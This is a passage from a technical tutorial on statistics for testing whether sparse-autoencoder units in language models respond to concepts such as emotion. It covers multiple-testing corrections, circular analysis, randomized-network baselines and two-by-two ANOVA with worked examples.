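Later results are more mixed. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the method to find units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Across 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, disabling the top-ranked units did not reduce performance significantly more than disabling random or bottom-ranked ones. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the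 bottom-ranked units reduced performance the most. Units found with arithmetic problems affected theory-of-mind scores more than units found with theory-of-mind stories. The theory-of-mind contrast had only ten stories per condition, which is very few for ranking so many units, so many of the top units may have ranked highly by chance. Jamaa and colleagues call for broader stimulus sets.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that disabling units by setting their activations to zero can damage a model simply because activations are seldom zero. Comparison with random units controls for this only if the random units have activations of similar size, and a localizer may well favour units with large activations. Hanna and colleagues also traced the parts of five models responsible for ten tasks and found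 little overlap between the parts for different grammatical tasks. These parts could still do each other's tasks better than they could do tasks that need reasoning or knowledge, so the models may have some shared mechanisms for grammar without having a single language network.

### What chance produces among 16,384 units

Suppose none of 16,384 units responds to emotion, and all of them fire often enough for a *t*-test to work properly. At a threshold of 0.05, about 819 of them will still appear to respond, because 5% of tests give a *p*-value below 0.05 when there is no real effect.

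The best of these units can look impressive. When there is no effect, the observed *d* varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of texts per condition. In a standard normal distribution, one draw in 16,384 exceeds 3.84 on average. The expected maximum of that many independent draws is slightly higher, about 3.97, because the largest draw is sometimes much larger. The best unit's expected *d* is therefore

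$$d_{max} \approx 3.97\sqrt{2/n}$$

With 20 texts per condition this is about 1.3, well above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call a large effect. (Estimating the standard deviations from so few texts adds noise, which raises it to about 1.4.) With 100 texts it is 0.56, and with 1,000 it is 0.18. Correlation between units lowers these values somewhat, because 16,384 correlated units give fewer independent chances of a high score.

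A *d* of 1.2 in a discovery set of 20 texts per condition is therefore very little evidence that a unit responds to emotion. With 1,000 texts per condition, the same *d* would be far larger than chance would produce.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 units, 0.05 becomes about 0.000003. If no unit has an effect, each *p*-value has a 0.05/16,384 chance of falling below this threshold, so the chance that at least one does is at most 0.05, regardless of how the units correlate. The correction can miss smaller real effects, because a unit needs an observed *d* of about 1.7 to pass with 20 texts per condition, or 0.21 with 1,000.

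The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure, which dates from 1995, is less strict because it controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the units selected. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a limit equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. With ten units, the limits rise in steps of 0.005:

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | At or below its limit? | Selected? |
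|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.050 | No | No |

The tester then finds the last row in the table whose *p*-value is within its limit, which is row 5, and selects the unit in that row and every unit above it. This includes unit 3, even though its *p*-value is over its limit. Without correction, six units would pass at 0.05. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, would keep only two.

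The 5% false discovery rate is guaranteed for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version covers any correlation by dividing every limit by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*m*, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 tests. Even where the ordinary guarantee holds, the 5% is an average over many studies. If thirty units respond to much the same passages, their false positives tend to appear together, so a single study may have anywhere from none to thirty.

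*Max-statistic permutation* uses the data to find out how high the best score would be by chance:

1. Compute *t* for every unit.
2. In a random half of the scenarios, swap the labels "emotional" and "neutral", keeping all wordings of a scenario together.
3. Recompute *t* for every unit with the swapped labels and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 1,999 times, deciding the swap for each scenario afresh.
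5. Give each unit the corrected *p*-value (1 + *b*)/2,000, where *b* is the number of recorded maxima at least as large as the unit's own absolute *t*.

In practice, tossing a coin for each scenario to decide whether to swap its labels is better than swapping exactly half of them, because it allows every possible relabelling. The tester applies each relabelling to all units at once, which preserves the correlations between them. If a dictionary contained every unit twice, the Bonferroni threshold would halve unnecessarily, but the maxima would stay the same. Ranking by *t* is important because, with raw mean differences, a few units on a large scale would produce all of the maxima and hide everything else.

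A permutation test can't easily replace the *t*-test under a Bonferroni correction, because the smallest *p*-value that *B* relabellings can give is 1/(*B* + 1). Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.05/16,384 would take at least 327,679 relabellings, while the max-statistic method needs only a couple of thousand.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a discovery set, where a few false candidates do little harm because a confirmation set will test them again. Max-statistic permutation is better when units are strongly correlated or mostly inactive, and when the tester wants to make claims about individual units from a single dataset. Bonferroni works well on the confirmation set because, with ten candidates, its threshold is 0.005, which a real effect of moderate size can meet.

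### Units that never fire

Many units in an SAE are silent on any small set of stimuli. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or open to dispute. He passed the activations at the last token of each prompt through an SAE with 16,384 units, and an average of 10.9 units fired per prompt. Those firings total about 930 and can involve at most that many different units, so more than 15,400 units were silent on all 85 prompts.

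A unit that is zero on every text cannot be a false positive, because its scores don't differ between conditions. Counting it as a test only makes the correction stricter. With 930 tests instead of 16,384, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.000003 to 0.00005.

Dropping silent units before testing is legitimate because the decision doesn't use the labels. Relabelling the texts doesn't change how many of them a unit fires on, so filtering this way can't select for units whose scores happen to match the labels. For the same reason, the tester can drop units that fire on too few texts to be informative. If there are 20 texts in each condition and a unit fires on 3 of the 40, there is a 12% chance that all three are emotional even when the unit has nothing to do with emotion. No pattern of scores could make that unit significant in a permutation test, so dropping it can't remove a significant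 result.

A filter that uses the labels can bias the later test. For example, keeping only the units that fire on at least 5% of the *emotional* texts favours units that happened to fire there, so a later test on the same texts will produce too many false positives. The tester can still use such a filter by repeating it inside every permutation. If the filter is label-free, the tester has to choose it before comparing the conditions, as with the pooling rule.

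### Circular analysis and inflated winners

In neuroscience, *circular analysis* or "double dipping" means choosing something because of its values in a dataset and then using those same values as evidence for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a critique of the field's use of statistics, cites a 2009 paper by Vul and colleagues that traced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour to this practice.

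Selecting a unit and measuring its effect on the same texts exaggerates real effects as well as producing false ones. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 units have a true *d* of 0.5 and the rest have none. With 20 texts per condition, the best of the 100 real units should have an observed *d* of about 1.3, because the largest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the other units should also reach about 1.3, so the top-ranked unit could come from either group, and its expected *d* on new texts would be 0.5 or 0 accordingly. With 1,000 texts per condition, the best real unit should reach about 0.61 and the best of the others only 0.18, so the ranking separates the groups and only slightly inflates the top unit's effect.

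Someone who relied on the 1.3 might make the confirmation set too small, with perhaps only 20 new texts per condition. If the true *d* is 0.5, a *t*-test on that many independent texts would detect the effect only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 64 texts per condition, or more after correcting for several candidates.

Lee's study shows how circular selection works and how to report it honestly. Its 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with an original statement, three variants and a coherent control. Lee selected two SAE units for each of four labels (coherent, contradiction, paradox and underdetermined). A unit qualified for a label if it fired on at least 5% of that label's prompts and had its highest average activation there, on a logarithmic scale. He ranked the qualifying units by the standardized difference between that average and their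 averages for the other labels, then plotted the selected units' activity on the same 85 prompts.

Any unit chosen this way will look selective in the plot, because the rule required its average to be highest for the right label. The rule also favours units that rarely fire, because standardizing the four averages gives the highest possible score to any unit that fires under only one label, however seldom. There were only 12 underdetermined prompts, so a unit could qualify for that label by firing on one of them.

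Unit 753, for example, fired on 3 of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on no others. If a unit fires on 3 of the 85 prompts at random, all three will be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so we would expect about one in twenty such units to look like this by chance. The prompts were also not independent. Eight of the 17 families were paradoxes, so a unit that responded only to one family's topic, such as barbers, would have had an almost even chance of looking like a paradox unit.

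Lee says that he selected and displayed the units using the same small dataset, reports no *p*-values for them and calls them candidates. He also checked them against the size of the activation vector. Several units that fire on most prompts correlated strongly with that size (up to 0.91), so their differences between labels may reflect it instead of meaning. This check takes little enough compute to run on every candidate.

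Another analysis in the same paper avoids the circularity. Lee trained a classifier at each of 35 depths in the model to tell coherent statements from the rest, and tested it on families it had not seen in training. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 79%, compared with 54% for a classifier that used only the number of tokens. At that depth, none of 1,999 shuffles of the labels within families matched this accuracy, which gives a *p*-value of 1/2,000. Lee multiplied the *p*-value by 35 because he had picked the best of 35 depths, which gave 0.0175. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a max-statistic permutation over depths would probably have given a smaller value. Neither correction addresses a confound that Lee acknowledges. Every coherent statement was a control, so the classifier may have detected how he wrote the controls.

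A confirmation set removes the inflation only if the tester fixes the layer and the firing threshold before looking at results on that set. Ferrando and colleagues chose units on half their entities, set the steering strength on another 10% and kept the remaining 40% for testing. AlKhamissi and colleagues described how their chosen units respond using sentences and non-words that they had not used to choose them.

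### Comparison with randomized networks

A corrected *p*-value on fresh texts shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference can still have nothing to do with what the model has learned.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for multiple tests, a standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers averaged the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They then correlated each layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, with whether the review was positive or negative.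 Although the network was untrained, a number of the correlations had *p*-values below 0.05.

These correlations were weak, and the researchers do not expect them to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The researchers deliberately omitted the correction to show what happens without it.

Correction does not help with a larger experiment in the same paper. The researchers took 1,000 review sentences and trained a classifier to predict sentiment from each layer of the ordinary, trained BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing. They then did the same with 100 randomized copies of the network and computed

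$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized copies that do at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

By this test, no layer of the trained BERT was significantly better than the randomized copies, although the later layers came closer. The classifiers' success was real, so correcting for multiple tests would not have removed it, and more reviews would only have made it more certain. Classifiers probably succeeded on the randomized copies too because a random network still receives the words, whereas the salmon's brain received nothing from the photographs. Sentiment can be predicted from vocabulary alone, as emotion could in the stories that Barenholtz tested.

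The comparison does not always give this result. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the randomized copies, but by much less than they beat guessing. Another test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, the researchers randomized everything except the initial word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that training added something about geography. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that a layer that fails to beat its randomized counterpart may still contain the information. The result only means that the method can't attribute that information to training.

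For SAE units the comparison takes more work, because unit 753 of a trained model has no counterpart in a randomized one. The tester has to train a new SAE on each randomized model's activations, select candidates from it in the same way and test them on the same confirmation set. The best unit from the real model should then beat the best units from the randomized ones. This standard is demanding because Heap and colleagues (2025) found units that look interpretable in SAEs trained on random transformers. Twenty randomized models are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, but they require training twenty more SAEs.

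Some comparisons take less compute but test narrower claims. Shuffling the labels, as in the permutation tests above, tests only whether the result could be due to chance. Randomizing a single block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. A random rotation of the activations preserves all their information but breaks the match between their directions and the SAE's units. If the best unit does equally well on rotated activations, the SAE's learned directions probably don't explain the result. Rotation can also change how often units fire, so the tester should compare firing rates before drawing that conclusion.

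A unit that only detects the word "crying" could have a close counterpart in a randomized network, because the word is in the input. If the emotion candidates beat those from the randomized network by a clear margin, they are less likely to be simple word detectors. They could still respond to formality, which a trained network also represents.

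## Analysing a two-by-two design with ANOVA

Each candidate has one score for every text in the confirmation set, and the texts fall into the four cells of the design. ANOVA divides the variation in a candidate's scores into parts due to emotion, formality, and their interaction, plus the variation that remains among texts in the same cell.

### The model, sums of squares and *F*

The model writes the mean of each cell as a sum of four terms:

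$$\mu_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij}$$

Here μ is the grand mean, the average of all four cells. The *main effect* of emotion, α, is the average of the emotional texts minus the grand mean, and β is the average of the formal texts minus the grand mean. The interaction term (αβ) is the cell mean minus the sum of the other three terms.

Suppose a unit averages 0.9 on formal emotional texts, 0.5 on informal emotional texts and 0.3 on both kinds of neutral text. The grand mean is 0.5. The emotional texts average 0.7, so α is +0.2 for emotional texts and −0.2 for neutral ones. The formal texts average 0.6, so β is +0.1 for formal texts and −0.1 for informal ones. Adding the grand mean and these two effects gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the formal emotional cell. The actual mean is 0.9, so the interaction term is +0.1. It is also +0.1 for informal neutral texts, and −0.1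 for the other two cells.

The *sum of squares* for an effect is its squared term added up over all the texts. With 10 texts per cell there are 40 texts, so emotion has a sum of squares of 40 × 0.2² = 1.6, and formality and the interaction have 40 × 0.1² = 0.4 each. The sum of squares within cells adds up the squared distance of each text's score from its own cell mean. If the standard deviation within every cell is 0.3, this comes to 36 × 0.09 = 3.24. The 36 is the number of *degrees of freedom*, the independent pieces of information behind the estimate. Each cell has 10 scores but only 9 degrees of freedom, because the cell mean and any 9 of the scores determine the tenth. Each effect in a two-by-two design has one degree of freedom, because a single number determines it.

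*F* is the effect's sum of squares per degree of freedom divided by the within-cell sum of squares per degree of freedom. It is 1.6/0.09, or 17.8, for emotion and 0.4/0.09, or 4.4, for each of the other two effects. If an effect is zero, the numerator and denominator estimate the same random variation, so *F* should be near 1. With 1 and 36 degrees of freedom, the *p*-value is about 0.0002 for an *F* of 17.8 and about 0.04 for an *F* of 4.4.

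The *omnibus F* tests all differences among the four cells at once. It pools the three effects, giving a mean square of (1.6 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8 and an *F* of 0.8/0.09 = 8.9. This is the average of the three separate *F* values when the cells are equal in size. Unequal cell sizes make the effects overlap, so they can't just be added together, which is another reason to drop all four versions of a scenario when one fails a check.

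*Eta squared* (η²) measures the size of an effect as its share of the total sum of squares. *F* does not measure effect size, because it also grows with the number of texts. For emotion, eta squared is 1.6/(2.4 + 3.24), or 0.28. *Partial* eta squared leaves the other effects out of the total and gives 1.6/(1.6 + 3.24), or 0.33, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), a study of how multilingual models move between languages, counts neurons whose activation depends on the language of the sentence. It requires a *p*-value below 0.05 and an eta squared (there called the correlation ratio) above 0.1 for a meaningful association, or above 0.25 for a moderately strong one. Such cutoffs need enough texts, because chance differences also raise eta squared. With 40 texts in four cells, a unit that responds to nothing has an expected eta squared of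 3/39, or 0.08, for all differences between cells combined.

### Three features with the same omnibus *F*

Three invented features show how much the omnibus *F* leaves out. Each has 10 texts per cell and a within-cell standard deviation of 0.3.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, formal emotional | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Mean, formal neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean, informal emotional | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
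| Mean, informal neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *F* for emotion (1, 36) | 17.8 | 5.9 | 0 |
| *F* for formality (1, 36) | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| *F* for the interaction (1, 36) | 0 | 5.9 | 17.8 |
| Omnibus *F* (3, 36) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The omnibus *p*-value is about 0.002 for all three, but only A looks like an emotion feature. B responds to formal emotional texts, such as letters of condolence, and its variation splits equally into two main effects and an interaction. In C, emotion raises the value by 0.4 in formal texts and lowers it by 0.4 in informal ones, so a *t*-test that pooled the two registers would find no effect of emotion.

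Ranking units by omnibus *F* therefore doesn't show which dimension a unit responds to, or whether it responds to more than one. A unit can even rise in the ranking by being less specific. If A also had a formality effect as large as its emotion effect, its omnibus *F* would double to 11.9. The same limit applies to a single factor with many levels. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses *F* to test whether the main directions of variation in a model's activations separate semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. A large *F* there means that some roles differ, but identifying which ones requires further comparisons.

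Neuroscientists have names for these patterns. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes a neuron like A as having "pure selectivity". A neuron with an interaction has "nonlinear mixed selectivity". One example is a neuron like B, which responds to a combination of properties but not to any of them alone. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* puts neurons like C, which have an interaction but no significant main effects, in a separate class.

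A tester should report the *simple effects* as well as the separate *F* values, because a significant interaction doesn't show what happens in each half of the design. The simple effects here are the effect of emotion in formal texts and its effect in informal texts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 language models, disabled each group, and measured the damage to both languages. The interaction was positive in all 17 models, meaning that the damage was greater overall in the targeted language. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In the other twelve, the result for Chinese was enough to produce the interaction.

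Some researchers sort units automatically by which of the three tests are significant. Nasr and colleagues did this in 2019 to find units in an image-recognition network that respond to the number of dots in a picture. They made seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three picture styles. A unit counted as number-selective if its *p*-value was below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for both style and the interaction. Of 37,632 units, 9.6% qualified.

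*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 per combination, about 2% of the units qualified, and with 80 none did. An untrained network tested on the original number of images had an even larger share of number-selective units, 12.8%. Zhang and Wu conclude that the original result came from using too few images for so many units. But chance alone doesn't explain these results, because if no unit responded to anything, about 1% would pass the rule at any sample size, including 80 images per combination. More likely, most of the units responded to style as well as number, and seven images per combination were too few to show it. The rule counts a non-significant style effect as no effect, so a small experiment makes units look more specific. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count, about 60% of the units still qualified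 with 100 images per combination.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach and found number-selective units in both an untrained network (7.7%) and a trained one (5.7%). The networks differed more on a harder task, choosing the picture with the higher proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots. A classifier using the untrained network's activations was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and one using the trained network's was right 60.6% of the time. Counting the units that passed the ANOVA rule did not reveal this difference.

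### Interactions made by a threshold

Because of the ReLU, a unit that only adds formality and emotion can produce the same pattern as Feature B, which seems to detect a combination of the two. Suppose formality and emotion each add 1 to the unit's *pre-activation*, the sum **w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ that goes into the ReLU, and an informal neutral text has a pre-activation of −1. The pre-activations for informal neutral, informal emotional, formal neutral and formal emotional texts are then −1, 0, 0 and 1. Emotion adds 1 in both registers, so there is no interaction. The ReLU turns these values into 0, 0, 0 and 1, which creates an interaction because emotion now adds 1 only in formal texts.

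Variation among real texts weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the pre-activations in each cell are normally distributed around the same four values with a standard deviation of 1, the average outputs are 0.08, 0.40, 0.40 and 1.08. Emotion adds about 0.3 to the average output in informal texts and 0.7 in formal ones.

The tester can check for this by running the same ANOVA on the pre-activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses pre-activations to score neurons for selectivity to psychological concepts. If the interaction appears only after the ReLU, the threshold has produced it, and B is no evidence that the model has a separate representation of formal emotion. Either way, B isn't specific to emotion, since formality affects it as much as emotion does. The tester still needs to analyse the outputs, because some differences between pre-activations may not matter. For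 example, a unit with a pre-activation of −5 on one text and −2 on another contributes nothing to the reconstruction in either case. In a TopK SAE, competition from other units can also produce an interaction, and the unit's own pre-activations won't reveal that.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Other interactions disappear when the scores are put on a different scale. For example, a unit might have means of 1 on informal neutral texts, 2 on formal neutral, 2 on informal emotional and 4 on formal emotional. Emotion adds 1 in informal texts and 2 in formal ones, which is an interaction. The base-2 logarithms of these means are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so on the log scale emotion adds 1 in both registers. Both descriptions are correct, because emotion doubles the unit's value in either register, and doubling a larger number adds more.

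*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised this problem for memory research. Psychologists measure the probability that someone recalls a word but want to draw conclusions about memory itself, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. An interaction in recall probability may therefore appear even when there is no interaction in memory. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

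An interaction is *removable* if some transformation that keeps the scores in the same order makes it vanish. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, show that this depends on how the interaction compares with the smaller of the two main effects, measured by the terms of the model:

- If the interaction is smaller, it is removable. The means 1, 2, 2 and 4 have main effects of 0.75 and an interaction of 0.25.
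- If it is larger, no such transformation can remove it. Feature C is an example, because emotion raises the value in one register and lowers it in the other, and a transformation that preserves order can't change that.
- If they are equal, as in feature B, the interaction is borderline. It survives only if emotion has exactly no effect in informal texts, or formality exactly none in neutral ones, which no sample can establish.

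Most interactions are borderline or removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four clearly could not be removed by any transformation.

Main effects can have the same problem, because the smallest of the three effects in any two-by-two table depends on the scale. Garcia-Marques and colleagues give an example that can be restated in terms of formality and emotion. A unit has means of 16 on formal emotional texts, 1 on formal neutral texts and 4 on both kinds of informal text, so the formal texts average 8.5 and the informal ones 4. In base-2 logarithms, the means are 4, 0, 2 and 2, and both registers average 2. Someone who reported only the main effects could call this unit sensitive or insensitive to formality, depending on the scale. Feature A does not have this problem, because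 its means are the same in both registers on any scale.

Someone testing an SAE unit has a reason to prefer the raw scale, which psychologists usually lack. The decoder multiplies the unit's value by a fixed direction, so a value of 4 contributes exactly twice as much to the reconstruction as a value of 2. An interaction in the raw values is therefore also an interaction in what the unit contributes. It doesn't follow that the unit "registers emotion more strongly" in formal texts, because equal steps in the raw value may not be equal steps in how strongly the unit registers emotion. Choosing the scale before seeing the results matters as much as choosing the pooling rule beforehand. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, many analysts use log(1 + *x*) instead, and on that scale the means 1, 2, 2 and 4 still show a small interaction.

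### How much data an interaction needs

The interaction can also be written as a difference between differences: the effect of emotion in formal texts minus its effect in informal texts. In this form its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Let there be *N* texts in total and a standard deviation of σ within cells. The main effect of emotion compares two averages of *N*/2 texts each, and the interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 texts each:

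$$SE_{main} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad SE_{int} = \sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 40 texts and a standard deviation of 0.3, these are 0.095 and 0.19.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) combines this doubled standard error with the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Suppose emotion adds 0.33 in formal texts and 0.20 in informal ones. The main effect is the average, about 0.27, and the interaction is the difference, 0.13. With half the effect and twice the standard error, the interaction's ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of *N*, making up the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many texts. In this example, 40 texts give about an 80% chance of detecting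 the main effect but a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and raising the latter to 80% would take 640 texts. The few small experiments that do detect the interaction overestimate it by a factor of more than three on average.

MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, seems to contradict this. It simulates two-by-two experiments with 40 participants and finds the same power, about 35%, for both main effects and the interaction. The disagreement is about how large an interaction to expect. The simulation makes all three terms of the model equal, which is feature B's pattern, where emotion has its full effect in one register and none in the other. The difference between differences is then twice the main effect, and this cancels the doubled standard error. In general, if the effect of emotion is smaller by a fraction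 *r* in one register, the interaction needs

$$\left(\frac{2 - r}{r}\right)^2$$

times as many texts as the main effect. This is 1 if the effect vanishes (*r* = 1), 9 if it halves, 16 if it falls by 40% and 81 if it falls by 20%. Before writing the stimuli, the tester should therefore decide how much weaker the response to emotion could be in one register before the label "emotion feature" became misleading.

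The comparison is different for someone who has already tested emotion in formal texts alone and wants to add informal ones. *Chapter 7 The ‘No-Way’ Interactions*, a guide to simulating the power of such designs, uses means of 20, 20, 20 and 25, the same shape as feature B. Detecting this interaction takes twice as many participants per cell as detecting the simple effect. If the effect falls by 70% instead of disappearing, it takes four times as many per cell, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada, so a study with 100 participants across two cells would need 800 across four.

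Data Colada also describes a common mistake, inferring an interaction because one simple effect is significant and the other isn't. Suppose emotion adds 0.35 in formal texts and 0.20 in informal ones, with 10 texts per cell and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each simple effect has a standard error of 0.13, so the *p*-values are about 0.01 and 0.15. The difference between the two effects is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.19 and a *p*-value of about 0.4, so these results don't justify concluding that the unit responds to emotion only in formal texts.

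Testers can also misread regression output. If the tester codes informal as 0 and formal as 1, and includes the interaction, the coefficient labelled "emotion" is the effect of emotion in informal texts only. For feature B, that coefficient is zero, but it becomes 0.46 if formal is coded as 0 and informal as 1. Coding the levels of both factors as −0.5 and +0.5, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* recommends, gives the main effect of 0.23 whichever formality level is coded as −0.5.

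### Zeros, unequal variances and tiny *p*-values

The *p*-values above assume that the scores in each cell are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in every cell. Sparse activations badly violate the assumptions of normality and equal variance. Feature B couldn't be the output of a ReLU, which is never negative. If a cell has no negative scores, its mean can be zero only if every text in it scores zero, and its standard deviation would then be 0, not 0.3.

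A more realistic version of B has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the formal emotional cell and does not activate in the other three. The average variance within cells falls to a quarter of what it was, and all four *F* values rise from 5.9 to 23.5. B would now rank far above feature A on omnibus *F* because it is inactive in three cells. The *p*-value for emotion also becomes too small. ANOVA uses 36 degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.00002, but three of the cells provide no information about random variation. With the 9 degrees of freedom from the active cell, the *p*-value is about 0.0009. The problem is worse for simple effects, because the pooled variance is too small for formal texts and too large for informal ones. A tester can avoid this by estimating each standard error from only the cells being compared.

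Many zeros also make the scores skewed. Suppose a unit fires with the same value on 5 of the 10 formal emotional texts and on nothing else. The *F* for emotion is 9.0, with a *p*-value of 0.005. If emotion made no difference and the five active texts were a random draw from the 20 formal ones, the chance that they would be all emotional or all neutral would be 0.03, more than six times the ANOVA's *p*-value. The smaller a *p*-value is, the more it depends on the normal curve being accurate in the tail, and 40 texts are too few to check that. A unit that takes the same positive value on all 10 formal emotional texts and is zero elsewhere has no variation within cells, so its *F* is infinite and its *p*-value is zero.

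For large samples the damage may be slight, at least for effects that are not borderline. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* repeated its ANOVA with a second statistical test and got highly consistent results. For small or sparse sets, a permutation test is safer. The earlier calculation of 0.03 was a small permutation test. To test emotion, the tester shuffles the labels "emotional" and "neutral" separately within the formal and the informal texts, which leaves any effect of formality in place. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, a study of single neurons, instead shuffled each neuron's firing rates across all conditions 1,000 times. This is simpler but turns the effect of every other factor into noise in the shuffled data, which can hide a smaller effect.

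The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the labels make no difference at all to the scores. The test can therefore give a small *p*-value when emotional texts have more variable scores, even if their average is the same. Shuffling labels also can't isolate the interaction, since two main effects make the cells differ even without one. If the scenarios are matched, the tester can instead compute the difference between differences for each scenario, randomly flip the signs of these values many times, and count how often their average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This works if the values would be spread symmetrically around zero without an interaction. Ten scenarios allow 1,024 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is about 0.002. That is small enough for a Bonferroni correction over ten candidates, but a correction over 16,384 units would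 require at least 20 scenarios.

A *two-part model* handles the zeros with two regressions. A logistic regression estimates how emotion and formality change the chance that the unit fires on a text. An ordinary regression, usually on logarithms, estimates how they change the unit's value on the texts where it fires. The two effects can differ. If a unit fires on 8 of 10 emotional texts with an average value of 0.5, and on 4 of 10 neutral texts with an average value of 1, both cells have a mean of 0.4 and ANOVA finds no effect of emotion. The two-part model shows that the unit fires more often on emotional texts and more strongly on neutral ones. With so few texts, the estimates are rough. If the unit never fires in some cell, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for that cell, and the tester needs a version that penalises extreme estimates.

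### Scenario as a random effect

The examples so far have treated the 40 texts as independent, but they would normally be ten scenarios in four versions each. Comparisons within a scenario cancel out whatever its versions share, which makes effects easier to detect. MRC CBU simulates the equivalent design with participants who each take part in all four conditions. When one person's scores have a correlation of 0.5, power rises from about 35% to about 60% for both the main effects and the interaction. The simulation analyses the data using a mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each participant, called a *random intercept*. For texts, the model would have a random intercept for each scenario.

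A random intercept isn't enough if the effect of emotion varies between scenarios. Suppose half of feature A's variance of 0.09 comes from baseline differences between the ten scenarios, and the effect of emotion averages 0.4 but varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model with only a random intercept averages this variation with the much smaller variation in the other two effects, which gives an *F* of about 21 for emotion (*p* ≈ 0.0001). A model that also lets the effect of emotion differ by scenario (a *random slope*) gives an *F* of about 12 (*p* ≈ 0.007).

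The full model has random slopes for emotion, formality and their interaction. These are hard to estimate from ten scenarios, and fitting often fails. With equal numbers of texts, a *t*-test on the ten per-scenario effects is equivalent and simpler. The tester runs separate tests for emotion, formality and the interaction (the difference between differences). Each test uses the variation of its own effect between scenarios and has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 36.

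## Showing that a feature does not respond to another dimension

Feature A, one of the three invented features with the same omnibus *F*, has an emotion effect of 0.4 and an observed formality effect of exactly zero. Calling it specific to emotion requires showing that formality has little effect on it, and even an *F* of zero doesn't show that. With 10 texts per cell and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the formality effect is 0.095. The 95% *confidence interval*, which contains every true effect that a two-sided test at 0.05 would not reject, runs from −0.19 to 0.19, so the true formality effect could be almost half as large as the emotion effect. If it were 0.19, a test at 0.05 with this sample size would fail to reject zero about half the time.

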